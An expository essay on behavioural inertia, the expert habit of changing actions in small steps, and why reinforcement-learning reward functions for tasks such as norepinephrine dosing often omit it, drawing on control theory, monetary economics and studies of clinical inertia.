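# Behavioural inertia: the expert preference for small changes that learned policies lack

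## What behavioural inertia is and why reward functions omit it

Behavioural inertia is a tendency to keep the current action or change it only in small steps. Skilled people show it in many kinds of work. For example, a nurse raises an infusion by one unit, an operator leaves a plant's settings alone, and a programmer fixes a program by editing three lines. Artificial agents that learn the same tasks often lack it, and may swing a dose from one extreme to the other or rewrite far more of a program than the task needs. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to maximise a numerical score. The score usually measures results and does not penalise abrupt changes. That omission matters only where the experts' small steps do some good, and some of those steps are only habit.

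### A nurse and two dose schedules

An intensive-care nurse is looking after a patient in shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low. A pump delivers norepinephrine (called noradrenaline in British and Australian hospitals), a drug that raises the pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The nurse titrates the drug, meaning she raises or lowers the dose until the pressure reaches a target. *Nurse autonomy in the management of vasoactive drugs* (Nor, de Rosso and colleagues, 2026) found that nurses in Brazil have less freedom to do this than nurses in the Australian and Swedish studies it reviewed.

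A patient has been receiving 4 micrograms of a drug a minute. Over the next hour, the nurse could give 4, then 5, then 6 micrograms a minute, each for twenty minutes, or she could give 0, then 10, then 5. Suppose the chart would show the same blood pressures at the start and end of the hour under either schedule.

The gentle schedule is ordinary practice. Safer Care Victoria's *Noradrenaline (Norepinephrine)* (2018), an Australian state guideline, gives steps of 0.5 to 2 micrograms a minute as an example. Pfizer's *LEVOPHED (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection*, the American label for one brand, warns that stopping the infusion suddenly may cause a marked fall in blood pressure. Identical readings are also plausible. According to the same label, the drug's effect becomes steady within five minutes and stops one to two minutes after the infusion does, so a collapse and a rebound can both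 occur between two entries on an hourly chart. In *Nurse management of noradrenaline infusions in intensive care units*, Hunter, Manias and Considine (2024) observed 14 nurse-patient pairs in Melbourne and found that blood pressures fluctuated constantly but nurses recorded them once an hour.

Reinforcement learning describes the nurse's problem in four terms. The *state* is the information about the situation on which she bases her decision, such as pressure, heart rate and laboratory results. The *action* is the dose. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, and a learned policy is one that comes out of training. The *reward function* is the numerical score that training maximises. In the standard form, which Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, set out for medical treatment, the patient is in state s_k at the k-th decision, the policy chooses action a_k, and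 training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + …

where r is the reward function and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

If r depends only on the charted pressures, the two schedules earn the same total reward, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Penalising the amount of drug may not change this. *medR* (2026), a method for designing clinical rewards, adds a penalty for each action to break ties between policies that bring a patient to the same recovery in the same time. But 4 + 5 + 6 and 0 + 10 + 5 both equal 15, so a penalty proportional to the dose leaves the two schedules tied. Penalising the square of the dose separates them (77 against 125), but only because one contains a high dose. The squared penalty ignores order, so it would be the same for a steady climb and a zigzag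 through the same doses.

An *action-change penalty* separates them for the right reason. It is a cost that grows with the difference between successive actions:

r(s_k, a_k) − λ |a_k − a_(k−1)|

where λ sets its weight. Starting from the earlier dose of 4, the changes add up to 2 in the gentle schedule and to 19 in the abrupt one.

### Three kinds of closeness

An agent that "changes little" may be staying close to any of three things, and designers have a separate tool for each.

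- **Its own last action.** This is behavioural inertia proper, and the tool is the action-change penalty.
- **What experts usually do.** The records from which an agent learns come from a *behaviour policy*, usually that of human professionals. *Conservatism* is training that keeps a learned policy near actions well represented in those records, or near some other reference policy. One such method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of treatments for which the data offer little support.
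- **The world as it would be without the agent.** An *impact regulariser* is a penalty on how far an agent's actions move the world from a *baseline*, the state of the world against which the designer measures the agent's impact.

The size of an action change does not determine whether the action is safe. If norepinephrine leaks out of the vein, it can kill the surrounding tissue, and a pump that holds its rate at 5 has an action change of zero while the injury spreads. For an overdose, Pfizer's instruction is to discontinue the drug until the patient stabilises. A clinician who does so follows expert advice and can prevent harm by making the largest downward change available.

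Staying close to what experts do can also conflict with staying close to how the world would be without intervention. A patient in shock may die without treatment, so a nurse who succeeds has moved the world a long way from the no-treatment baseline. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example of this conflict. Alice had kept a toy train running by giving it a fresh battery. A robot then took over, rewarded only for standing at a purple door. Each of two side-effect penalties counted the next battery change as a side effect, and the robot failed to keep the train running under either one.

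The choice of baseline matters. In another of their tests, one of these penalties applied to any change from the starting scene, including the train's position on its track. The robot immediately stepped on the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The train would have kept moving without the robot, so the starting scene is a different baseline from what would have happened in the robot's absence.

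### Why the reward leaves inertia out

Designers write rewards around the outcomes they want. Sepsis, which is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, is one example. In *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), the agent receives +1 at the end of the record if the patient survived and −1 if not. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020) examined a richer reward, with points for changes in organ function and blood lactate as well as for survival. That reward also had no term for how fast the dose changes, and the learned policy made extreme jumps in dose far more often than the clinicians had.

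A reward based only on patient outcomes could in principle teach a policy to avoid abrupt changes, since changes that killed patients would lower the reward. But this is hard to learn from hospital records. Survival is recorded only once, at the end of a long stay, and depends on many other things. Clinicians also tend to avoid abrupt changes, so the records contain few examples of the harm such changes cause.

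Some evidence suggests that what designers leave out of a reward function affects how aggressively an agent treats patients. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) links outcome-based rewards to more aggressive treatment than a reward learned from clinical notes. The comparison is observational and concerns how much treatment patients receive, not how quickly the dose changes.

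A reward of the form r(s, a) also cannot depend on the previous dose unless the designer includes that dose in the state. Jia and colleagues therefore had to add the change of dose to the state before they could train a gentler policy. Adding this information makes it possible to penalise large changes, but the designer must still write the penalty into the reward. In the diabetes simulator used in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), the agent observes the current insulin rate, but its reward depends only on blood glucose.

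Frost and colleagues also show how the steps can disappear from the data before training begins. Of 50 studies that trained agents on health records, 43 had first resampled the records into regular intervals, usually by averaging. Hourly averaging turns both 4-5-6 and 0-10-5 into a dose of 5. Sepsis researchers commonly use four-hour intervals, but clinicians work much faster than that. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, the median delay was 14 minutes between a high glucose reading and an increase in insulin, and 8 minutes between a low reading and a reduction. Intervals of one to four hours merged separate decisions. In more than 70% of cases, they also made the clinician's response appear to come before the measurement that prompted it.

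Experts also fail to mention much of what they know. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports on three experts whom researchers filmed teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway through the neck. Compared with a full list of the steps, their teaching left out 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. The sample is small, but the explanation is plausible well beyond surgery. Skill becomes automatic, and people do not describe what they no longer notice doing. Experts do state such rules when they write for people outside their specialty. BACCN's *Safe management of Inotropes and Vasopressors*, which critical-care nurses wrote for staff from other wards, says that nobody may give these drugs in a sudden large dose, let them run out or pause them without the intensive-care team's decision.

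Shah and colleagues connect this omission with the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence that arises because a full description of an action has to cover everything that stays the same as well as what changes. People forget to ask for conditions that already hold, so a designer who has only ever seen smooth dosing would not think to ask for it.

Some reward functions do penalise changes. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a framework for managing chronic disease, deducts 0.01 whenever the medication differs from that of the previous step and gives a bonus of 2.5 for bringing the disease under control. The deduction is the same whatever the size of the change, so it discourages frequent changes but gives no reason to prefer small ones. On the nurse's problem, it would favour a single change from 4 to 6 over two steps of 1.

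### Four explanations of an expert's small steps

If experts do not state the preference, a designer can try to infer it from their behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the reward that a person writes down as only one piece of evidence about the reward they intend, and their behaviour as another. When the nurse chooses 5 over 10, an algorithm can infer that she prefers the result of 5 if it assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones. But the same small step fits four different explanations, and Hunter, Considine and Manias describe nurses' decision-making about this drug as poorly understood.

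**The expert may value steadiness for its own sake.** A programmer may think it right to leave a colleague's work as she found it, even where a rewrite would run equally well. If so, the designer should add an action-change penalty to the reward and keep it however good the agent becomes, weighted by how much of the outcome people would give up for steadiness. But the designer may mistake a method for a value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. A reward learned from their transcripts may come to favour the short abstentions themselves, and an artificial therapist that maximises it might induce them repeatedly without ever building up to a cure.

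**Clinicians may prefer small dose changes because large ones carry risks that the reward function omits.** Norepinephrine has a half-life of about 2.4 minutes, so a change of dose affects the patient almost at once. A rapid decrease can make blood pressure collapse, and a rapid increase can raise it too far or disturb the heart's rhythm. The best remedy is to include these risks in the reward, for instance by scoring the continuous pressure trace instead of the hourly chart. Where that is impossible, a penalty on action changes is a reasonable substitute, provided that it varies with the risks it represents. Jia and colleagues point out that intravenous fluids have a half-life of hours and that changes in them are less dangerous, so a uniform penalty would be too weak for norepinephrine or too strong for fluids.

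**The expert may be uncertain.** A nurse who does not know how strongly a patient will respond can raise the dose by 1, watch, and raise it again. Pfizer's label supports this approach, since staff should check the blood pressure every two minutes until they reach the desired effect. Here the reward may need no extra term. The agent needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty and the chance to learn from each response, so that it can take larger steps as it learns more. A fixed penalty on changes would keep its steps small even after it had learned how the patient responds.

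**It may be habit.** One harmful form of habit in medicine is *therapeutic inertia*, the failure to start, intensify or reduce treatment when there is good reason to. The Melbourne nurses held blood pressure above its target, and during weaning the patients' pressure stayed level or rose as the dose came down, which suggests that some of them could have come off the drug sooner. White (2025) reports similar findings from a large multi-hospital study, in which patients on such drugs had an average pressure above 70 mmHg, higher than guidelines recommend. Neither finding proves habit, since a margin above the target may be a deliberate precaution. If it is habit, the designer should keep it out of the reward and be wary of conservatism, because a policy that stays close to the experts will reproduce their habits along with their skill.

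### The test: would a fully informed expert still want the small step?

We can tell protection from habit by asking whether the expert would still want the small step if she were fully informed. She would then know how this patient would respond to every dose and what every change of dose would do, including effects that no chart records. If she would still go from 4 to 5 to 6, the inertia protects something, and a reward function that omits it is incomplete. She would do this if she values steadiness itself or if abrupt changes cause hidden harm.

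Uncertainty complicates the test. A nurse who took small steps only because she did not know the right dose would set it directly once she knew it, but her earlier caution was still sensible. So if the answer is "no", it also matters whether the fully informed expert would advise the small step to a colleague who knows only what the nurse knew at the time. If she would, the inertia is protective for as long as the ignorance lasts; otherwise it is habit.

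The test resembles one from moral philosophy. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a check for status quo bias, the tendency to favour a state of affairs because it is the present one. If someone thinks that raising a quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, they have to explain why its present value happens to be about the best. The reasoning, quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test*, is that few of the possible values can be optimal even locally, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord add that the challenge can often be met. For example, a nurse who would neither raise nor lower a dose of 5 could have a good explanation even if 5 isn't ideal, because changing the dose does harm in itself. Their test concerns whether the present setting is right, while the question about the fully informed expert also covers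 how fast to leave it.

No real expert is fully informed, so the answer has to come from evidence, such as trials that compare slow changes with fast ones, measurements of what happens between the usual readings, and cases where experts themselves move fast. The answer can also differ for the same nurse and the same drug. When she weans a recovering patient off norepinephrine, she would have reason to go slowly even with more information, because a sudden fall in blood pressure is a known danger. If she discovers an overdose, however, more information would only lead her to stop the pump sooner.

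## Theory: when small changes are the best policy

Control theory, statistics and economics offer several reasons for moving in small steps, and most come with a formula for how small the steps should be. Much of the work comes from economists who study central banks, which raise interest rates to lower inflation and cut them to raise it. Most of the calculations below define the loss from missing a target as the square of the error, so an error of 2 gives a loss of 4 and an error of 10 gives a loss of 100.

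### Costs of changing the action

Let a* be the action that would be best if changing it were free, p the previous action, and k the weight on the harm that a change does. A decision-maker who looks one step ahead chooses the action a that minimises

(a − a*)² + k(a − p)²

The derivative is 2(a − a*) + 2k(a − p). Setting it to zero gives

a = (a* + kp) / (1 + k)

which is a weighted average of the best action and the last one. With k = 1, a best action of 10 and a start at 0, the actions are 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and each step halves the remaining gap. With k = 0.25 they are 8, 9.6 and 9.92.

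An agent that looks only one step ahead moves too little, because it ignores that a larger move today also reduces the loss in every later period. A planner that minimises the sum of all future losses still shrinks the gap by a constant factor q at each step, but q now solves kq² − (1 + 2k)q + k = 0. For k = 1, q ≈ 0.38 and the actions are 6.2, 8.5 and 9.4.

The agent approaches the target gradually because the penalty squares the change. The action-change penalty in the nurse's example was proportional to the change, so a jump from 4 to 6 carries the same penalty as two steps of 1. A proportional penalty discourages zigzags but gives no reason to approach the target slowly. Under a squared penalty, the jump adds 4k and the two steps together add 2k. A proportional penalty can also stop the agent short of the target. An agent that starts at 0 and minimises (a − 10)² + 2|a − p| goes straight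 to 9 and stays there, because moving to 10 would reduce the first term by 1 and add 2 to the second.

Some costs do not depend on the size of the change. Starting an air conditioner's compressor wears it about equally whether the room is one degree too warm or five. If every change has the same cost F, a partial move saves nothing over a full one, so the agent either jumps to a* or stays at p. It jumps when the loss from staying, (a* − p)², exceeds F. With F = 4, it ignores gaps of up to 2 and closes larger ones in a single move. The range of deviations from the target within which a controller does nothing is called a *deadband*. The deadband is narrower when the benefit of a change lasts. If the new setting will stay useful for T periods, the agent jumps when T(a* − p)² exceeds F, so with T = 16 it ignores only gaps of up to 0.5.

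*"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes* (Attouch and Soubeyran, 2009) bases a general theory of behaviour on this kind of comparison. Its agent knows only the neighbourhood of its present position, and moves when the improvement, multiplied by how long the agent can use it, outweighs a given share of the cost of moving. High costs of moving produce small local steps, and an agent that also insists on a large enough gain at each step eventually settles into a permanent routine, which may be worse than any local best. A series of decisions to stay, each reasonable given the cost of moving, can therefore leave the agent well short of its goal.

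### Noisy measurements

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on industrial quality, used a funnel to show how correcting errors can make them worse. Someone drops marbles through the funnel at a target and may move the funnel between drops. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes four rules that Deming compared. One is to leave the funnel aimed at the target. Another is to move it after every drop by the full distance of the last miss, in the opposite direction. According to the Deming Institute, Deming used the word "tampering" for changing a process without first studying why it varies.

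The harm is easy to calculate. Let m be the distance between the funnel's aim and the target, and e the random scatter of a single drop, with variance σ². The marble lands at m + e. If the operator corrects a fraction g of that miss, the next aim is

m − g(m + e) = (1 − g)m − ge

Once the process has settled down, the aim has the same variance V before and after each correction, so V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ². Solving for V gives gσ²/(2 − g). Adding the scatter of the drop itself gives a total variance of

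2σ² / (2 − g)

Without correction (g = 0) the variance is σ², and with full correction (g = 1) it is 2σ². The scatter in past drops is independent of the scatter in the next one, so an operator who responds to it only adds a second source of error.

The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* reports the same pattern with a catapult. Volunteers who adjusted their shots to hit the target value had the most variation. Variation fell markedly when the team held the catapult still and launched the same way each time.

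Another of Deming's rules is to set the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. Errors then accumulate, so the variance after n drops is nσ². The marbles drift from the target without limit, even though the operator never moves far from the last result.

Leaving the funnel alone is best only because nothing else moves. Now suppose that between drops the true level of the process also shifts at random, with a step variance equal to σ². The equation becomes V = (1 − g)²V + g²σ² + σ², which gives

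V = σ²(1 + g²) / (g(2 − g))

V is smallest when g² + g − 1 = 0, so the best g is about 0.62. The table gives the total variance, including the scatter of the drop, in multiples of σ².

| Fraction corrected (g) | Stable process | Drifting process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 3.89 |
| 0.62 | 1.45 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the drifting process, correcting the full deviation works better than correcting only 0.2 of it, and making no correction fails completely. More generally, if the step variance is h times σ², the best fraction g solves g² + hg − h = 0. It is about 0.10 when h is 0.01 and about 0.92 when h is 10. The best fraction therefore depends on how much of a typical deviation is real rather than noise.

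Deming's warning applies only to processes that are stable enough. In *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, Macgregor (1990) accepts that active control can increase variance but argues that it seldom does in the continuous process industries, where it had worked very well for decades. A patient in shock probably resembles the drifting process more than the stable one. A nurse who never corrected the dose would do badly, even if many individual readings reflect only passing fluctuations.

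### Uncertainty about what the action does

In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a decision-maker who does not know exactly how strong an action's effect will be. Suppose the aim is to change some quantity by x, and each unit of the action u changes it by an uncertain amount with mean b and variance s². The expected squared miss is

(x − bu)² + s²u²

The first part is the miss on average. The second is variability that the action itself introduces, and it grows with the size of the action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

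u = bx / (b² + s²)

If the effect per unit of action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best action is 0.8 of the full response. Suppose the distance to cover is 10. The full response of 10 has an expected loss of 25, all of it from variability. A response of 8 has an expected loss of only 20, with 4 from missing by 2 on average and 16 from variability. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, explains that the decision-maker accepts a miss on average in exchange for a less volatile result. Random disturbances that add to the outcome do not change the best action, because their size does not depend on what the decision-maker does.

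Central bankers often cite this result. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, comparing it to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose potency is uncertain. But the reduction is modest unless the uncertainty is very large. Martin (1999), in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, writes the best fraction of the full response as 1/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the effect divided by its mean. When v is 0.1, the fraction is 0.99. To justify a response of only one-fifth, v would have to be 2, and if the uncertainty followed a bell curve, the action would then have a 31% chance of doing the opposite of what the decision-maker intended. Brainard's argument supports reducing a response by a fifth much better than it supports covering a tenth of the distance at a time.

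Brainard's model also has only one decision, so it covers the size of a response but not its spread over time. Martin separates three effects that people often confuse: a smaller response at a given moment, a response spread over a longer period, and a smaller response in total. Suppose a gap of 10 persists until someone closes it, and the decision-maker corrects 0.8 of what remains each time. The average responses are 8, 1.6, 0.32 and so on, which add up to 10, so the decision-maker does as much in total but takes longer. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* similarly finds that gradual adjustment is optimal in general in its dynamic version of the problem.

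These calculations leave out learning. If a patient's sensitivity to a drug is unknown but constant, each response provides evidence about it, but small dose changes can give poor estimates. Suppose the blood pressure reading has random noise with standard deviation n. Dividing the observed response by the dose change u gives an estimate of the sensitivity with standard deviation n/u, so a step of 1 gives twice the error of a step of 2. Raising the dose by one unit and watching is informative only if one unit moves the pressure by more than its ordinary fluctuations, or if the nurse can watch long enough to average them out.

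### Uncertainty that calls for a stronger response

Uncertainty about how the system behaves on its own can favour larger changes. *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* (Shupp, 1976) shows this in a simple model of government spending. Uncertainty about the policy's effect makes the best response smaller, while uncertainty about how much of the present gap will carry over into the next period makes it larger.

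A two-step example shows why. Suppose the next gap is cy − u, where y is the present gap, u is the action, and the carry-over c has mean 1 and variance s². The action itself costs u². At the second and last decision, the best action is half the gap, which leaves an expected loss of (0.5 + s²) times the gap squared. Each squared unit of gap that remains after the first decision therefore costs K = 1.5 + s² in total, counting the loss from the gap itself. The first action minimises K(y − u)² + u², apart from a constant, and the solution is

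u = Ky / (K + 1)

The best first action closes 0.6 of the gap without uncertainty and 0.71 with s = 1. The uncertainty multiplies the remaining gap, so closing more of it early leaves less to multiply. Shupp notes that the result depends on the action carrying a penalty. Without one, the agent would already close the whole expected gap and would have no reason to do more under uncertainty.

Economists have since applied this argument to inflation. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank may need to respond more strongly when it does not know how persistent inflation is. The stronger response disappears from his model if the bank cares only about inflation, although Roger Craine had found one in a single-target model in 1979. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, traces the disagreement to the order of two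 modelling steps, which can determine whether uncertainty changes the best policy at all. Söderström first expressed inflation as a deviation from its average and then assumed that its persistence was independent of other shocks to it. If the modeller assumes independence first, subtracting average inflation afterwards makes persistence and the shocks vary together. With a positive inflation target, the uncertainty then raises the interest rate that the bank should set, even when inflation is on target.

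Other results use *robust control*, which chooses the policy whose worst possible outcome is the least bad, without using probabilities. Giannoni found in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* that robust interest-rate rules generally respond more strongly than rules designed without uncertainty. In 2024, economists at the International Monetary Fund used a robust approach to argue for insuring the euro area against unexpectedly persistent inflation.

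Barlevy shows that the robust method does not always produce strong responses. Suppose the decision-maker in Brainard's problem knows only the range in which the effect lies. If every value in the range is positive, the robust action is the target divided by the midpoint of the range. This is the full response for an effect between 0.5 and 1.5, and two-thirds of the full response for an effect between 0.5 and 2.5. If the effect might be negative, the robust action is to do nothing, which is far more cautious than Brainard's own answer.

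The robust response becomes stronger when persistence is in doubt. Suppose a fraction ρ of each disturbance carries over to the next period, the decision-maker offsets a fraction f of the last disturbance, and ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The avoidable part of the loss is proportional to

(ρ − f)² / (1 − ρ²)

The denominator is small when ρ is close to 1, because lasting disturbances build up. Setting f at the midpoint, 0.6, gives a loss of 0.47 if ρ is 0.9 but only 0.10 if ρ is 0.3. The worst-case loss is smallest at f = 0.71, where the two losses are equal. Barlevy adds that a decision-maker who gave symmetric probabilities to the possible values of ρ would also choose an f above the midpoint, so the stronger response comes from the kind of uncertainty rather than from pessimism.

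A strong response can still be inertial. In *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, Giannoni found that uncertainty may both strengthen a central bank's response and make the best interest rate depend more on its own past values.

### When other people anticipate the caution

In Brainard's model, nobody reacts to the policy before it happens. But firms do react to central banks in advance, by raising prices when they expect inflation. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) argue in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* that such reactions can defeat the purpose of a cautious response.

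A simplified version of their argument uses the earlier numbers. A shock would push inflation 10 units above its target, and the bank offsets 0.8 of the pressure it sees. If expectations stayed fixed, it would respond by 8 and inflation would be 2 too high. But firms foresee the remaining inflation and build it into their prices. If they expect inflation to be E units too high, the pressure is 10 + E and the bank leaves 0.2(10 + E) of it. Expectations are correct when E = 0.2(10 + E), which gives E = 2.5. The bank then faces a pressure of 12.5 and offsets 10 of it. A bank that ignored the uncertainty would also respond by 10, but here inflation is still 2.5 too high.

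The trouble arises because the bank takes expectations as given each time it decides. Dupraz and colleagues suggest that society might do better with a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, even though that person would respond too strongly to shocks nobody foresaw. They also review work by Michael Woodford in which a bank that can commit in advance moves interest rates with inertia. A bank that can't commit can approximate this by penalising abrupt changes. Such an action-change penalty is useful even if nobody minds the changes themselves, because it makes future policy easier to predict.

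The bank's problem could arise wherever people plan around an agent's habits, as when colleagues expect a maintainer to postpone difficult repairs. It does not arise with the dose of norepinephrine, because the response of a patient's blood vessels does not depend on expectations about the nurse.

### Delay and irreversible harm

Delay can turn a sensible correction into an oscillation. Suppose that at each step a controller removes a fraction g of the deviation, but works from the previous deviation because the latest reading has not arrived:

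y_(t+1) = y_t − g y_(t−1)

If the deviation has been 10 for two steps and the controller corrects it fully (g = 1), the next values are 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, and the cycle repeats for ever. With g = 0.25, the next values are 7.5, 5, 3.1 and 1.9, and the deviation keeps shrinking towards zero without crossing it.

When readings are one step old, the deviation's behaviour depends on the solutions of z² − z + g = 0, where g is the share of the measured deviation that the controller corrects at each step. If g is at most 0.25, the solutions are real and the deviation fades without oscillating. Between 0.25 and 1 the oscillations shrink, and above 1 they grow. If the reading were up to date, the controller could correct the whole deviation in one step. With readings two steps old, the largest share it can correct without causing oscillation falls to 4/27, or about 0.15.

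The oscillation happens because the controller responds again to an error it has already corrected. A controller that remembers its recent actions and can predict their effects can do better than small steps by making the full correction once and then waiting. For such a controller, delay is a reason to wait between changes, but the changes can be large. This requires good predictions and a state that includes the recent actions, which simple learned policies may not observe. Doctors face the same choice between waiting and adjusting again with warfarin, a blood thinner whose full effect takes days to appear.

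Waiting for more information can be valuable when an action might do irreversible harm. Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 40% chance of doing permanent harm of 10. Treating now is worth 2 on average (6 − 4). If a test tomorrow will show which case applies, the doctor can wait and treat only if the treatment will help, which is worth 6 on average. Waiting is better as long as the day's delay lowers the expected value by less than 4. Economists call this advantage *option value*.

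If the doctor could undo the treatment tomorrow with a total loss of 1, treating now would be worth 5.6 (6 − 0.4), and waiting would no longer be worthwhile if the delay reduced its value by more than 0.4. Waiting also loses its value if no new information will arrive. When delay causes permanent damage, as it can in untreated shock, the argument favours acting at once. If a day's delay causes a loss of 5, waiting is worth only 1.

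Small steps are a compromise between acting and waiting. If permanent damage begins above some unknown dose, an agent that raises the dose by 1 at a time and stops at the first sign of trouble will exceed the threshold by at most 1. With steps of 5, it might exceed the threshold by almost 5. This protection requires the sign to appear before the next increase. If the sign takes three steps to appear, even an agent taking steps of 1 may already be more than 3 units past the threshold.

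### When extreme switching is best

Engineers have known since the middle of the twentieth century that the best control can consist entirely of extreme actions. Suppose a cart must travel 100 metres, starting and finishing at rest, with an acceleration of at most 1 metre per second squared in either direction. The quickest method takes 20 seconds: accelerate as hard as possible for 50 metres, then brake as hard as possible for the remaining 50. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*.

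The reason is visible in the mathematics. At every moment, the best acceleration u minimises

1 + p₁v + p₂u

where v is the speed, the 1 counts passing time, and p₁ and p₂ measure how a small change in position or speed would alter the time still needed. This expression is a straight line in u, so its lowest point lies at one end of the permitted range. The best u is −1 when p₂ is positive and +1 when it is negative. In this problem p₂ changes at a constant rate, so it changes sign at most once, and the cart needs at most one switch.

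Penalising effort changes the best policy. If the cart minimises the squared acceleration over a fixed journey time, its acceleration falls steadily from its highest positive value to an equally large negative one. Within the same limit of 1, this smooth journey takes at least 24.5 seconds, 22% longer than the fastest journey. Its total squared acceleration is about 8.2 instead of 20, a reduction of 59%. Designers make this kind of trade-off when they add smoothness penalties to robots.

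The same mathematics applies to many rewards that do not penalise changes in the action. If a reward scores only the state, and the state changes at a rate proportional to the action, the expression to minimise is again a linear function of the action. The best policy then takes the smallest or largest allowed action, except in periods when the slope is zero. A learned policy that swings between the minimum and maximum dose may therefore have solved the problem the designer posed rather than failed in training.

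But bang-bang control needs an accurate model. If the cart's brakes are 10% weaker than expected and it starts braking at 10 metres per second, it needs 55.6 metres to stop instead of 50, so it overshoots by more than 5 metres. Near the target, delay and noisy readings can make such a controller switch back and forth.

### The conditions for small and large steps

| | Theory favours small steps when | Theory favours large steps when |
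|---|---|---|
| **Cost of a change** | the harm grows faster than the size of the change | the cost is fixed, and the gap is outside the deadband |
| **Measurements** | most of each deviation is noise | the true level drifts quickly |
| **Uncertainty** | the strength of the action's effect is in doubt | acting is costly, and the gap may persist or grow |
| **Other people** | they do not anticipate the policy | they anticipate caution and act on it |
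| **Delay** | the controller cannot account for earlier actions | it can predict their effects, and then waits |
| **Irreversibility** | the action may do lasting damage and news is coming | inaction may do lasting damage |
| **Goal** | smooth effort has value | speed is all that matters and the model is accurate |

Several of these conditions often hold at once. When a patient has dangerously low blood pressure, uncertainty about the drug's effect is a reason to take smaller steps, but the risk of organ damage is a reason to act fast. The nurse can do both by taking small steps close together. Norepinephrine acts so quickly that five increases of one unit can be made in about 25 minutes. With a drug that took days to act, the same five steps would take weeks, and she would have to choose between caution and speed.

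Noise, uncertain effects, delay and the risk of lasting damage would give the fully informed expert no reason to prefer small changes. She would still prefer them if large changes did disproportionately more harm.

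## Records of how experts act, and what they can reveal

Doctors and central bankers leave long records of their decisions, and they usually change treatments or interest rates slowly or not at all. A designer can't easily tell from these records whether experts value steadiness itself, because an expert's last action often reflects things that nobody wrote down. For example, a doctor may keep a patient on a drug because it is working, and if the records omit that reason, the doctor can seem reluctant to change drugs even if they would readily switch.

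### Years between a high reading and a new drug

The medical literature on inertia began with blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar, which can stay too high for years without causing symptoms. In *Clinical inertia*, Phillips, Branch and colleagues (2001) introduced the title term, which most later authors treat as a synonym for "therapeutic inertia". They attributed the inertia to doctors overestimating the care they provide, using "soft" reasons to put off a change, and lacking training and practice organisation aimed at reaching targets.

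Some of the longest measured delays come from diabetes treatment. Khunti, Wolden and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Inertia in People with Type 2 Diabetes*, followed 81,573 people in British general practice records for up to about seven years. They measured how long doctors took to add another drug after a reading of 7% or more on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over roughly three months. For people taking one oral diabetes drug, the median wait for a second was 2.9 years. Fewer than half of those taking two had received a third by the end of the study, so their median wait is known only to exceed 7.2 years. Of the people who took three oral drugs and had an HbA1c of at least 8%, only 22% had started insulin by the end of the study.

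Khunti and colleagues could not identify dose increases in the database, so a doctor who doubled the dose of a tablet counts in these figures as having done nothing. Their study therefore shows that doctors were slow to take the large step of adding a drug, but not whether they took smaller steps in the meantime.

Almigbal, Alzarah and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Inertia in the Management of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, reviewed 25 studies with 575,067 patients. Reported rates of inertia ranged from 18.1% in Spain to 85.8% in the United States, but the studies used different criteria. Some delays were much shorter than the British ones. One study found a median delay of 17.1 months before treatment was intensified when HbA1c was between 8% and 9.9%, and 10.1 months when it was above 10%. Responding sooner to larger deviations makes sense if changes are costly, though even patients with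 the highest readings typically waited most of a year.

### When inaction is appropriate

In 2011 Giugliano and Esposito argued that clinical inertia may be a safeguard, a way for doctors to allow for uncertainty in the guidelines. Esposito, Giugliano and two colleagues later questioned how the British diabetes study defined inertia. A frail elderly patient may need a looser target, because very low blood sugar is dangerous. In their *Response to Comment on Khunti et al* (2014), Khunti, Wolden and colleagues accepted that some patients need individual targets and said the database did not record them. But average HbA1c was already above 8.4% at the start, and they doubted that individual targets could explain so large a gap. Two of the five authors worked for Novo Nordisk, an insulin maker that also funded editorial support for the work.

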